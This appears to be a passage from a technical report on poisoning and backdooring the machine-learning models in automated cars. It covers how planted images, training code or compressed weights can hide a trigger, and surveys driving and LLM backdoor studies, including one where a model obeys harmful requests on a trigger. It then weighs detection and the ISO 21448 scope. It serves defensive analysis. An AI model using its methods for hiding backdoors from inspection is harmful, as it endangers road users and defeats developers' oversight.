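| Labelling | A worker at the supplier, or an intruder in its systems | Labels, boxes and extra images | Edit history, or disagreement with a second labeller |
| Selection | An engineer who maintains the filtering script | Which images reach the training set | A list of chosen images that doesn't match the stated rule |
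| Training | An engineer, a cloud provider or the maintainer of a library | The loss function, the images in memory or the weights | Code history, or a different result from an independent training run |
| Compression | An engineer, or the supplier of the compression tool | The weights, after the main tests | Different outputs from the full and compressed models |
| Release | Someone with access to the update server | The whole model file | A digital signature that doesn't match |

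Tampering with what fleet vehicles record is of limited use to an attacker when people label the recordings. If an attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign and fleet vehicles film it, a competent labeller will still write "stop", so the images teach the model to ignore the square. The attacker also needs the wrong label, which makes the labelling supplier a more natural target. End-to-end models are different because they can learn from what the human driver did next, so a person who contributes recordings of their own driving controls both the image and the "correct" answer.

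An attacker can manipulate training data by changing which scenes are selected. A fleet can record far more than a developer can label, so a script picks out the useful scenes. If the attacker edits this script to leave out signs with stickers on them, the model will probably become worse at reading such signs, even though every remaining file is genuine and every label is correct.

A car's computer has less memory and power than a data centre, so developers often compress the finished model by rounding its weights to fewer digits or deleting the smallest ones. Someone who controls training could in principle choose weights so that the model behaves normally at full precision and has the backdoor only after rounding. The developer therefore has to test the compressed file that goes into the car.

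*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, divides poisoning by what the attacker alters: the data set, the learning algorithm or the finished model. ETSI considers the data set often the most direct route, and very hard to check because large data sets tend to come from many sources. Because careless collection can also degrade data, as ETSI notes, a wrong label does not prove that an attack took place.

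### How planted images change the weights

Poisoning is an optimisation problem on two levels, because the attacker chooses data and the developer then trains on them:

$$\max_{D_p}\ G\big(w^*(D_p)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(D_p)=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup D_p}L\big(f(x;w),y\big),\quad |D_p|\le k$$

Here $D$ is the honest data, $D_p$ is the set of planted examples and $k$ is the largest number of examples the attacker can plant. The lower level, on the right, is ordinary training on the whole data set, which produces the weights $w^*$. At the upper level, the attacker looks for planted examples that give weights with a high score $G$ on the attacker's goal. In the poisoned-data case, $G$ could be the share of stop signs with a yellow square that the trained model classifies as "speed limit".

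An exact solution is out of reach in practice. The attacker would have to train a complete model to score each candidate set, and usually doesn't know all of $D$. Attackers who want a backdoor take a shortcut: they decide on a trigger in advance, add it to some images and give those images the label they want. The developer's training then amounts to minimising a joint objective:

$$\min_{w}\ (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(f(x;w),y\big)\Big]+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\Big[L\big(f(T(x);w),y^*\big)\Big]$$

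The function $T$ adds the trigger to an image, $D_s$ is the set of images the attacker starts from (here, stop signs), $y^*$ is the attacker's label and $\rho$ is the poisoned share of the training data. The first term is low when the model labels ordinary images correctly, and the second is low when it assigns the attacker's label to images with the trigger. An attacker who trains the model can set the balance between the terms directly, while one who only plants data can influence it only through the number of planted images.

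A small $\rho$ can be enough because the two terms hardly conflict. Hardly any correctly labelled images contain a yellow square, so nearly all the images that do contain one have the attacker's label, however large the rest of the data set is. The model lowers both terms at once by learning the square as an exception. If the attacker instead labelled ordinary stop signs "speed limit", those labels would contradict thousands of correct ones and have little effect on the model.

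### Why an ordinary test set does not reveal the backdoor

In a hypothetical example, with invented numbers that resemble the experimental results below, a manufacturer trains a model on 100,000 sign images. Of these, 2,500 (2.5%) are planted images of stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". Without the planted images, the model would classify 98.0% of ordinary signs correctly. With them, it classifies 97.9% correctly, but it also classifies 90% of stop signs with a yellow square as "speed limit". The table shows how three tests would score the models trained with and without the planted images.

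| Test | Score without backdoor | Score with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary signs, correctly labelled | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 images held back from the supplier's delivery | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| 200 stop signs with a yellow square, correctly labelled | 98% | 10% |

In the first test, the backdoored model gets ten more images wrong out of 10,000 than the clean model. Chance would typically change the score by about 14 images from one test set to another, so a difference this small would not prompt an investigation.

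A manufacturer that compared the two models' scores on the second test would choose the backdoored one. Developers commonly set aside part of a data set for testing, and here that part contains 250 planted images with the attacker's labels. The clean model classifies almost all of them as stop signs, which the test counts as errors, while the backdoored model classifies 225 of them as speed limit signs, which the test counts as correct.

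Only the third test reveals the backdoor, and it would need far fewer than 200 signs. The chance that the backdoored model reads three marked signs correctly in a row is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. But it is hard to know which mark to put on the signs. A trigger doesn't have to be a sticker, and stickers alone have 20,000 possible combinations with just ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and twenty positions.

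### Backdoors in driving models

The yellow square comes from BadNets, a 2017 study that planted backdoors in a traffic-sign classifier. Later studies have used triggers that look natural and targeted other parts of the driving system.

In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew a heart on traffic signs in fluorescent ink, which is invisible until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. An attacker can therefore prepare the sign in advance and activate the trigger for a particular car. The backdoors made models miss a sign, detect a valid sign on a blank panel, or mistake one sign for another. Yuan and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the model and uploads it to a public platform, so their main results do not depend on getting a certain share of poisoned images past a developer.

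Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, attacked a video world model, which predicts the next few camera frames so that a second model can plan a path. They took real eight-frame recordings, inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames, and left the last four unchanged. The world model learned to predict that this rider would disappear, and the planner, though trained only on clean data, then tended to drive straight on.

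In the third study, *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked DriveVLM, a vision-language model that answers questions about driving scenes. They are a different group from the one that tested production cars. Their trigger had two parts, graffiti on a wall and a question in Chinese instead of English.

| Study and target | Poisoned share | Success with the trigger | Performance without the trigger |
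|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, sign detectors | Attacker trains the model | 96–100% | Detection accuracy down 0.14% on average |
| Shuai and colleagues, video prediction and planning | 2.5% | 70.0% | Slightly better on both measures |
| Shuai and colleagues, video prediction and planning | 5% | 86.2% | Slightly better on both measures |
| Wang and colleagues, smaller DriveVLM | 2.5% | 75% | Five of seven text scores up, two down |
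| Wang and colleagues, smaller DriveVLM | 5% | 85% | Five of seven text scores up, two down |
| Wang and colleagues, smaller DriveVLM | 10% | 100% | Five of seven text scores up, two down |

All three show the same pattern as the worked example, with a high success rate when the trigger is present and little or no loss of performance on other inputs. They provide weaker evidence about cars on the road.

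The ink results come from 104 phone photographs of real signs, taken from five metres away. The attack's success rate fell sharply once the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. In the stop-sign simulations described earlier, a car at 30 mph has to start braking about 15 metres away, which is within that range, but nobody drove a car past the signs. The example output for a misread sign was "stop", so the misreading test is closer to an unwanted halt than to a missed stop sign. The test in which the sign vanishes better matches the poisoned-data case.

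In the rider experiment, an attack succeeds if the world model erases the rider and the planner continues when it should slow or yield. An unpoisoned model did this 12.5% of the time, so the poison does not cause every failure. Shuai and colleagues compared planned paths with the correct reaction and did not measure collisions. They also tested the 5% model with a rider in blue and a yellow bicycle, which triggered the same behaviour in 24.6% and 31.4% of cases respectively. Testers might therefore notice an unusual number of failures around cyclists without finding the exact trigger.

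The graffiti result is less alarming when the two parts of the trigger, the graffiti and a question in Chinese, are considered separately. Graffiti alone succeeded 10%, 15% and 65% of the time on the smaller model at the three poisoning levels, and 5%, 10% and 20% on the larger one. The Chinese question alone reached at least 60% on the smaller model and 90% on the larger. An attacker who sprays graffiti on a wall does not control the language in which the car's software questions its model. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the test used few triggered examples, perhaps only twenty.

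Lane detection is another target. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) used mud spots of varying shapes as the trigger. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), Liao, Cao and colleagues planted cones or patches of mud that make the lane markings vanish, shift sideways or rotate in the model's output. They give 10% as an example of how much of the training data an attacker might need to poison.

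Liao and colleagues show how an attacker can approximate the upper level of the poisoning problem without training a new model for every attempt. They take a trained network of the same design as the target and calculate how strongly each part of the picture affects its loss. They then put the trigger on the most sensitive patch of road, and an image generator paints it to fit the scene. On four lane-detection models, average success rose by 10.87% over earlier methods. But the attacker needs access to the original training data and must know which model the victim will use, which is more access and knowledge than a labelling worker would normally have.

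In trajectory prediction, the trigger can be a movement. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) concludes that standard performance measures cannot expose such a backdoor. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a pattern of driving by several nearby cars activates a backdoor in end-to-end driving agents. The researchers also trained the agents to ignore patterns that only resembled the trigger, so that ordinary traffic would not activate the backdoor by accident. A person checking the poisoned images one by one would find no strange object in them.

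### How many planted examples an attacker needs

Most of these studies report poisoning as a percentage, but the absolute number matters more for an attacker at a labelling supplier. In a data set of ten million images, 2.5% would mean planting 250,000 of them, which is hard to do without being noticed.

Evidence from language models suggests that the real number may be far lower. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text that trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models,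 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Fine-tuning is closer to the practice of driving developers, who often adapt an existing model with data from contractors. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

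If the same held for driving, 250 planted images would be enough in a data set of ten million, and one person could plant them in an afternoon. The argument about the joint objective gives some reason to expect this, because extra clean images without yellow squares do not contradict the planted ones. The driving experiments above can't show whether this is true, because Shuai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues varied the poisoned share while keeping the data set the same size, so the number and share of poisoned images rose together.

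There are also reasons to expect a higher number in driving. A trigger phrase is always the same string of characters, whereas a yellow square changes with distance, angle and light, so the model may need many examples to recognise it. Data from real roads also contains counterexamples, such as correctly labelled stop signs with harmless yellow stickers. The language-model backdoors had simple effects, such as gibberish or a switch from English to German, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. The exact figure of 250 therefore probably doesn't apply to driving, but a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that a larger data set weakens the attack.

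### Pretrained models and training code

A developer who downloads a pretrained model receives its weights but often not the training data, and so may be unable to check that data for planted images. ETSI notes that a model built on another model can inherit its backdoor.

Fine-tuning on clean data only partly removes a backdoor. If none of the new examples contain the trigger, the loss does not directly penalise the backdoor. The researchers behind the mud-spot attack say that fine-tuning may weaken it to some extent. When Souly and colleagues continued training a language model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the full safety training used for commercial language models.

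Checking a download against the original publisher's file can reveal changes made in transit, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, as in the fluorescent-ink study. It can also miss a backdoor if it covers only part of the product. Wang and colleagues left the main weights of DriveVLM untouched and put the backdoor into a small set of added weights. Adding weights this way is a common method of fine-tuning large models with less computing power. A developer could confirm that the main file is authentic and still install the backdoor with the added weights.

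An attacker may be able to corrupt a model by changing only the training code, without touching any stored data or downloaded model. Training code routinely crops, brightens and rotates images in memory to add variety. A few extra lines could paste a yellow square onto one stop sign in forty and swap its label. The data set on disk would stay clean, so inspecting its files would not reveal the attack. ETSI describes this kind of attack in general terms, as a modification of the learning algorithm that makes the model err on certain samples but still perform correctly on the client's test set.

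The defence here is ordinary software discipline. A second engineer reviews each change, the developer keeps every outside library at a fixed version, and the training program saves a sample of images and labels as the model received them. Those samples would show the yellow squares directly. A developer can also repeat the training with independently written code and compare the two models. Their weights will differ even without tampering, because training involves random choices, so the developer has to compare their behaviour, which can miss the manipulation if the trigger is unknown.

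### Manipulated maps

A stored map can reveal a misread sign only if the map is correct and was made independently of the car's sign recognition. Suppose a manufacturer uses the car's sign-recognition model to build the map from fleet recordings. If that model has a backdoor, it enters a false speed limit in the map wherever the trigger appears. The map then contains the same error that the car makes, so comparing the two does not reveal it.

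An attacker could also edit the map without touching any model. A single database change can delete a stop line, raise a speed limit or move a lane edge by half a metre. Where the manufacturer updates the map from vehicle reports, false reports could have the same effect. Requiring reports from three vehicles before accepting a change prevents a single faulty car from altering the map, but does not stop an attacker who controls three accounts.

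Maps are easier to audit than models, however. An engineer can look up a stop line and see when it changed, who authorised the change and which recordings supported it, but nobody can find the yellow square by reading through a model's weights. The manufacturer can also compare map entries with road authority records, and hold back any change that removes a stop or raises a speed limit until a person has reviewed it. On the road, the car can compare the map with its sensor data, though roadworks often cause mismatches without any tampering.

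### Provenance records and signatures

A provenance record states where each image came from, who labelled it and what happened to it afterwards. A company can protect the record and the image by signing them. A program calculates a hash of each file, a short number that in practice changes if the file does, even by one pixel. It then uses a key that only the signer holds to create a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since it was signed.

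Signing protects data against later changes, but not against poisoning that has already happened. If an attacker has planted images in the data before the supplier signs it, the supplier signs them along with the rest of the delivery, and the manufacturer's check succeeds because nobody changed the files in transit.

The gap is smaller if signing starts earlier. The recording vehicle can sign each image, and each labeller can sign each label from a personal account. An outsider can then no longer slip in edited images, as the yellow-rider attack requires, but a dishonest labeller with a valid account can still mislabel genuine images.

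The record is most useful after the manufacturer finds manipulated data. If engineers know which account labelled a planted image, they can pull out everything else from that account and list the released models that were trained on that data. Without the record, they would have to recheck the whole data set.

### Searching for planted images and triggers

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* recommends that companies inspect their data sets by hand. How well that works depends on the share of planted images, discussed above. If 2.5% of the images have planted labels, a second labeller who checks 200 random images has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If 250 of ten million images are planted, the chance is about 0.5%. The manufacturer would have to check some 120,000 images for a 95% chance of finding even one, which would look like an honest mistake. Inspection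 also finds little when the labels are genuine, as with the yellow rider, although in that case a checker could watch whole clips and question why a cyclist disappears between two frames.

Software can search for images that differ from others with the same label, either in their pixels or in the patterns they produce inside the model. Attackers respond by making the poisoned data look ordinary, which is why they used the painted cones and mud. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023), which disguised its triggers as realistic movements, found existing defences "not very effective".

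Other software looks for triggers while the model is in use. STRIP, a method from 2019, blends the incoming picture with several unrelated ones. Blending makes an ordinary sign unreadable, so the model's output varies. A strong trigger tends to produce the same output in every blend, and STRIP flags pictures where this happens. Against the fluorescent heart, STRIP reduced the attack's average success rate by only 2.88 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues explain that the heart is partly transparent and sits on the sign itself, so blending disturbs the trigger as well. They also compressed all the images, including those used for training, to try to destroy fine patterns. Because the heart is not a fine pattern, the attack's success rate stayed at 96% or higher.

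Retraining from scratch on trusted data is the most reliable way to remove a backdoor that came from planted images. It is also the most expensive, because the developer has to repeat both the training and the validation. It works only if the starting model and the training code are also clean and the engineers know which images to leave out.

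## What the SOTIF standard says about machine learning and about attackers

A model trained only on clean data can still misread a faded stop sign. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, gives manufacturers a method for finding such weaknesses and reducing the risk from them. They can use the method to describe both example cases, even though the standard excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope.

### From an insufficiency to harm

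The hazard model starts with a functional insufficiency, in either specification or performance. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft that ISO put to a vote that year, gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. If the specification covers faded signs but the trained model often misreads them, the insufficiency is one of performance.

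The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition occurs, such as low sun. The vehicle may then behave hazardously by driving through the junction without stopping. Harm follows only if someone is in the way and nobody manages to avoid the collision.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the car supplier Bosch, describes an intermediate step in ISO's model called the output insufficiency, which is a wrong output from one part of the system. The paper gives the example of a new type of sign that requires drivers to stop. A model that has never seen the sign may mistake it for another sign that also requires stopping, in which case the output is wrong but the car still stops.

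In the 2021 draft, ISO calls a weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency until engineers have shown that it can lead to hazardous behaviour. By that definition, many of the published sticker attacks have shown only potential insufficiencies. For example, in simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the most effective original attack hid the sign from the detector, but the car still stopped.

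### Known and unknown scenarios

Engineers can only analyse the triggering conditions they have thought of, so ISO sorts driving scenarios into four areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists them as follows. The stop-sign examples are hypothetical.

| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A clean sign in daylight, which the model reads correctly |
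| 2 | Known, hazardous | A faded sign in low sun, which the developer knows the model misreads |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A sign under a film of ice, which nobody has tested and the model misreads |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A sign on an unusual post, which nobody has tested but the model reads correctly |

The aim is to reduce the risk from the two hazardous areas. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes identifying a hazard as moving it from unknown to known, and mitigating it as moving it from known and unsafe to known and safe.

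The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), sets out the process in Clauses 5 to 13. The manufacturer specifies the function (Clause 5), identifies hazards and sets criteria for acceptable risk (Clause 6), and looks for potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions (Clause 7). If the risk is too high, the manufacturer modifies the system, restricts where the function may operate, or arranges for a person to take over (Clause 8), and then updates the specification. It plans its tests (Clause 9), evaluates known scenarios (Clause 10) and then unknown ones (Clause 11), and decides whether to recommend release (Clause 12). Clause 13, which ISO added in 2022, covers monitoring once customers are using the function.

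It may seem impossible to evaluate scenarios that nobody has thought of, but a developer can put a limit on how often they cause trouble. Suppose the car fails at a fraction $p$ of stop signs, and test vehicles approach $n$ signs on ordinary roads. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

$$(1-p)^n$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 300,000 approaches without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the car fails at fewer than one sign in 100,000. This works even if the developer has no idea what might cause a failure. But it assumes that the signs in the test are a fair sample of the signs the car will meet later.

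### What the scope covers and excludes

In the scope, ISO lists two kinds of functional insufficiency:

- insufficiencies of specification of the intended functionality at the vehicle level
- insufficiencies of specification, or performance insufficiencies, in the implementation of electric or electronic elements in the system

The standard applies where safety depends on a system's awareness of its situation and that awareness comes from complex sensors and algorithms. It covers driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver not paying attention while using a Level 2 system. It also covers remote operation, and communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions, when these can lead to safety hazards.

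ISO then lists five exclusions. Three are faults covered by ISO 26262, hazards from the technology itself (such as eye damage from a lidar beam), and electric shock, fire and similar dangers. The other two are "cybersecurity threats" and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". ISO calls the latter feature abuse, and the 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool a system that checks for hands on the steering wheel.

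Feature abuse is a poor description of putting stickers on a stop sign, because the person doing it isn't using the car's system. If this case is out of scope, it is because it counts as a cybersecurity threat.

The wording of this exclusion has changed over time, and so has the overview table in the standard's introduction, which shows which standards cover which causes of hazards. The table below compares the current edition with the 2021 draft and with the specification that the current edition replaced, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019). SAE J3061 is an older guide to vehicle cybersecurity.

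| Subject | 2019 specification | 2021 draft | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation levels | 1 and 2; higher levels may need more measures | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | No separate entry | No separate entry | ISO 21448 |
| Attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO 21434 or SAE J3061 | ISO/SAE 21434 or SAE J3061 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Active infrastructure and communication between vehicles | Other standards | ISO 21448 and others | ISO 21448 and others |
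| Vehicle surroundings, including other road users and passive infrastructure | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 and others |
| Wording on security | Security "not addressed" | No application to attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | No application to cybersecurity threats |

Under the 2021 wording, a manufacturer could have argued that an attack with a sticker exploits a weakness in perception, not a security vulnerability, because the attacker doesn't bypass a password or enter a network. The term "cybersecurity threats" is broader and makes that argument harder to defend, but the overview table still has the narrower phrase.

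Other rows of the same table, however, suggest that ISO 21448 may cover altered traffic signs. ISO assigns the effects of passive infrastructure, which presumably includes traffic signs, to ISO 21448. It also assigns reasonably foreseeable misuse "by other road participants" to ISO 21448, together with ISO 26262. A pedestrian who defaces a sign might count as such a participant. ISO excludes intentional alterations to the system's operation from foreseeable misuse, but a person who alters a sign has not altered the system.

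The same sticker on a stop sign can fall under SOTIF or ISO/SAE 21434, depending on why someone put it there. A sticker advertising a concert is part of the vehicle's surroundings, so it belongs to SOTIF. If someone put it there to make cars crash, it is an attack, which ISO leaves to ISO/SAE 21434. A bored teenager's sticker could fall under either, depending on whether the teenager meant to fool cars, and an engineer analysing the incident may never learn that.

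The exclusion limits what a manufacturer has to do to follow ISO 21448. A SOTIF team can still test signs with stickers on them, and would need to test some if it takes the vehicle's surroundings seriously. But it does not have to consider whether somebody might choose the stickers to cause a failure.

### What the annexes contain

All four annexes of ISO 21448, including the part on machine learning, are "informative", which in ISO standards means they contain guidance rather than requirements. A manufacturer can therefore conform to the standard without following them.

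ISO sells the full standard, and the free preview ends before the annexes. The contents list of the 2021 draft shows that Annex D covers driving policy (D.1), machine learning (D.2), maps (D.3) and communication with other vehicles or infrastructure, known as V2X (D.4). In that draft, D.2 is titled "Implications for machine learning" and takes up about six pages. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), a slide presentation by a head of regulatory affairs, lists the published D.2 under the same title. The titles don't show whether ISO recommends any particular defence against poisoned data or altered signs.

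The introduction to the 2022 edition lists three possible causes of hazardous behaviour in a system without faults: the system may be unable to perceive its environment correctly, lack robustness to variations in sensor input or in the environment, or make unexpected decisions. ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. Lack of robustness to input variations fairly describes the weakness that evasion attacks exploit, though the introduction does not mention attackers there.

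The SOTIF standard includes V2X messages and maps in the evaluation of functional insufficiencies if they can affect SOTIF, and it refers to D.4 for guidance on V2X. One of its examples is automated valet parking, where the vehicle and the car park may share route planning and object detection. If a map has the wrong speed limit because the survey is out of date, the error is therefore a matter for SOTIF, but if an intruder entered the same wrong limit in the database, the intrusion is a cybersecurity threat.

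The 2019 specification had a two-page annex on machine learning, Annex G, "Implications for off-line training". Off-line training takes place during development, not in the vehicle on the road. Annex G was also informative, and D.2 appears to be its successor.

In Annex G, ISO warns that training can introduce systematic faults, and suggests that developers may need to follow safety standards for the data collection and learning system as well as for the vehicle. The process it describes has these steps:

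1. The developer collects data on test tracks, in simulation and on public roads.
2. People annotate the data, and others can check the annotations.
3. The developer trains the model and tests it on the training data against set limits, such as acceptable rates of false detections and misses. If the model fails, the developer collects more data or changes the training.
4. The developer tests the model again on a database that people have collected and annotated separately.

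The separate database is there because the model may have learned coincidences. If most of the stop signs in the training data stood next to trees, for example, the model might partly rely on the trees. ISO also recommends a process failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers look for ways each step of the training process could go wrong. They examine the range of vehicles, drivers, routes and driving conditions in the data, the annotation and the checks on it.

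The annex covers unintentional problems. ISO refers to "unintended bias or distortion in the collected data" but does not discuss deliberate mislabelling. A backdoor is also a misleading correlation in the training data, but one that somebody put there on purpose.

### The two example cases in the SOTIF process

The table shows how a manufacturer could apply the main steps to both cases if it ignored the exclusion of cybersecurity threats.

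| Step | Altered-sign case | Poisoned-data case |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | The car enters a junction without stopping | The car enters a junction without stopping |
| Find the insufficiency | The model is sensitive to small, high-contrast patches | The model has learned to read stop signs with a yellow square as "speed limit" |
| Find the triggering condition | Stickers on a stop sign | A yellow square, known only to the attacker |
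| Modify the system | Train with altered signs, or compare the sign with a map | Recheck labels and retrain, once somebody suspects a backdoor |
| Test known scenarios | Drive past signs with many kinds of sticker | The car passes, because no test sign has the square |
| Evaluate unknown scenarios | Test drives meet some stickers, but probably not the worst pattern | Test drives almost never meet the square |
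| Monitor in use | A report of a missed stop can lead engineers to the sign | No incident occurs until somebody shows the square |

The process handles the altered sign reasonably well. Stickers on signs are common enough for an engineer to list them as a potential triggering condition, and the manufacturer can test the complete vehicle by driving it past signs with printed stickers on them. Abrecht and colleagues use nearly the same example to explain the hazard model. An "adversarial patch in the scene" is the triggering condition, the model's brittleness is the source of the insufficiency, and the missed stop sign is the output insufficiency. They mention adversarial training and sensor fusion as possible mitigations.

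The poisoned-data case also fits the standard's terms, but its process probably wouldn't find the backdoor. A backdoor is an unknown hazardous scenario, and the attacker wants it to stay unknown. An engineer listing triggering conditions will think of snow, glare and graffiti before a yellow square of a particular size. Statistics from test drives don't help either. The model may really fail at fewer than one sign in 100,000, because almost no signs carry the square until the attacker puts one up.

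The measures in Annex G would help in some cases. An annotation check can find planted images if they make up a large enough share of the data. In the earlier worked example, the backdoored model had a false advantage when tested on images held back from the supplier's own delivery. A separate test database would not reveal the backdoor, but it would remove that advantage, provided the manufacturer uses people whom the attacker doesn't control to prepare it. That may mean using a different labelling supplier.

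A failure analysis of the training process could help more if engineers asked how someone might tamper with each step as well as how it might go wrong by accident. ISO 21448 also has a subclause on SOTIF work distributed among several companies, and a manufacturer could use its supplier agreements to require a record of who labelled each image. Both measures would be the manufacturer's own additions to the SOTIF process, since attackers are outside the standard's scope.

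This case has no clear classification. In ISO's 2019 wording, the bad training data may have introduced a systematic fault. The resulting model has a performance insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers. An attacker caused both, so the case is also a cybersecurity matter. If a manufacturer has separate teams for faults, performance insufficiencies and cybersecurity, each team might expect another to check the supplier's data.

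### Whether a weathered sign and an attacked sign expose the same weakness

Some engineers would ignore intent when drawing the boundary. A model that misreads a stop sign because of a small white patch does so whether the patch is peeling paint or an attacker's sticker. Fixing the weakness protects against both, and a manufacturer that treats stickers only as a security problem may overlook a defect that will also cause failures without an attack. The example from Abrecht and colleagues supports this view, as does the JRC's observation that poor generalisation can cause failures with or without an adversary.

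The main objection concerns frequency. Abrecht and colleagues note that safety engineers typically define risk as exposure multiplied by severity. If $c$ stands for the condition of a stop sign, the risk from misread signs is

$$R=\sum_{c}P(c)\,q(c)\,S(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of approaches on which a car meets a sign in that condition, $q(c)$ is the probability that the car then fails to stop, and $S(c)$ is the expected severity of the result. Weather, wear and ordinary vandalism determine $P(c)$ for natural conditions. An attacker instead looks for the condition with the highest $q(c)$ among those that stickers can produce, and then creates it.

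Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a fleet makes one million approaches to stop signs a day, and a certain pattern of marks makes its cars fail to stop 80% of the time. If the pattern occurs by chance on one approach in ten million, the fleet can expect 0.08 failures a day, or one every 12.5 days. The 300,000 test approaches described above would have had only about a 3% chance of including the pattern. If an attacker then puts the pattern on a single sign that the fleet's cars approach 200 times a day, the expected number of failures rises to 160 a day, or 2,000 times the natural rate, although the model has not changed.

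The attacker can also raise $S(c)$ by choosing a junction with fast cross traffic. An acceptance criterion based on natural frequencies therefore gives no assurance about an attack. ISO's 2021 draft includes an example of such a criterion, in which the developer uses traffic statistics to derive a reasonable level of risk, expressed as one accident per a given number of kilometres. These statistics cover only past traffic, so they can't predict how often someone will put up a sticker designed to fool a particular model.

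A SOTIF team could respond by assuming that the worst sticker is always present and requiring the car to stop anyway. The team would have some justification, because rare, severe events can matter as much as frequent, milder ones, as Abrecht and colleagues point out. But a manufacturer that did this for every possible attack would probably never release a car. It has to decide which attacks are plausible enough to design against, and to do that it must estimate what attackers can do. ISO/SAE 21434 provides for such an estimate.

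The weakness is also probably not always the same. In the classification by Abrecht and colleagues, having too few examples of a rare condition, such as a badly faded sign, would be a problem of how well the data cover the real world, while brittleness is a problem of the network itself. They warn that very different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output and need different mitigations. Adding thousands of pictures of faded signs should help with faded signs but may do little against a pattern that an attacker has calculated from the model's gradients.

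A manufacturer could test this by retraining the model with more weathered signs, letting an attacker design new stickers for the retrained model, and measuring how often the car fails to stop. If the failure rate falls sharply, the weathered and stickered signs exposed largely the same weakness. If it hardly changes, the manufacturer has two separate weaknesses to fix.

The argument is more convincing at the level of the whole vehicle. A car that relies on a single camera reading, with no map or other check, is vulnerable to a misread sign whatever caused the misreading. ISO 21448 covers this design shortcoming whether or not someone caused the error deliberately. Field monitoring also applies to both accidental and deliberate errors, but the time allowed for a response should differ. The manufacturer has some time to investigate if there is one failure every twelve days, but if there are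 160 a day at one junction, it needs to notice within hours and route its cars around the sign.

### Adversarial examples as SOTIF tests

A manufacturer can also use attack methods without expecting an attack. Yan and Yin note that researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity subject, but they propose using them to evaluate and improve SOTIF. They argue that developers cannot ignore malicious signs and obstacles, because these are part of the environment in which automated cars operate. They also link adversarial robustness to how hard AI algorithms are to explain and how uncertain their outputs are.

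Yan and Yin specifically suggest testing perception systems with universal adversarial examples, which apply a single disturbance to many different images instead of calculating a new one for each. They say that such examples can simulate bad weather and sensor failures, and that developers can use the failures found in testing for further training. They also mention randomised smoothing and fast forms of adversarial training as tools for SOTIF. They present all this as a direction for future research that has so far received too little attention.

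The proposal is compatible with ISO's existing recommendations. ISO lists injecting potential triggering conditions as an example of a verification measure in the introduction to the 2022 edition, and a calculated disturbance is one way to produce such a condition. Searching for these disturbances should also find failures faster than test driving, because the search is directed towards inputs that the model gets wrong. In the example above, a search might find the dangerous pattern in an afternoon, while test cars would need some ten million approaches to encounter it once on average.

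The developer's choice of disturbances matters. For their universal examples, Yan and Yin cite a benchmark of common image corruptions and a study of procedural noise, which a program generates from a formula. Both kinds affect the whole image, so they resemble fog or a failing sensor more than a few stickers on a sign. A model that passes a test with them may still fail when someone has altered a sign. A test for that case would have to restrict the changes to the sign, as Eykholt and colleagues did with their mask.

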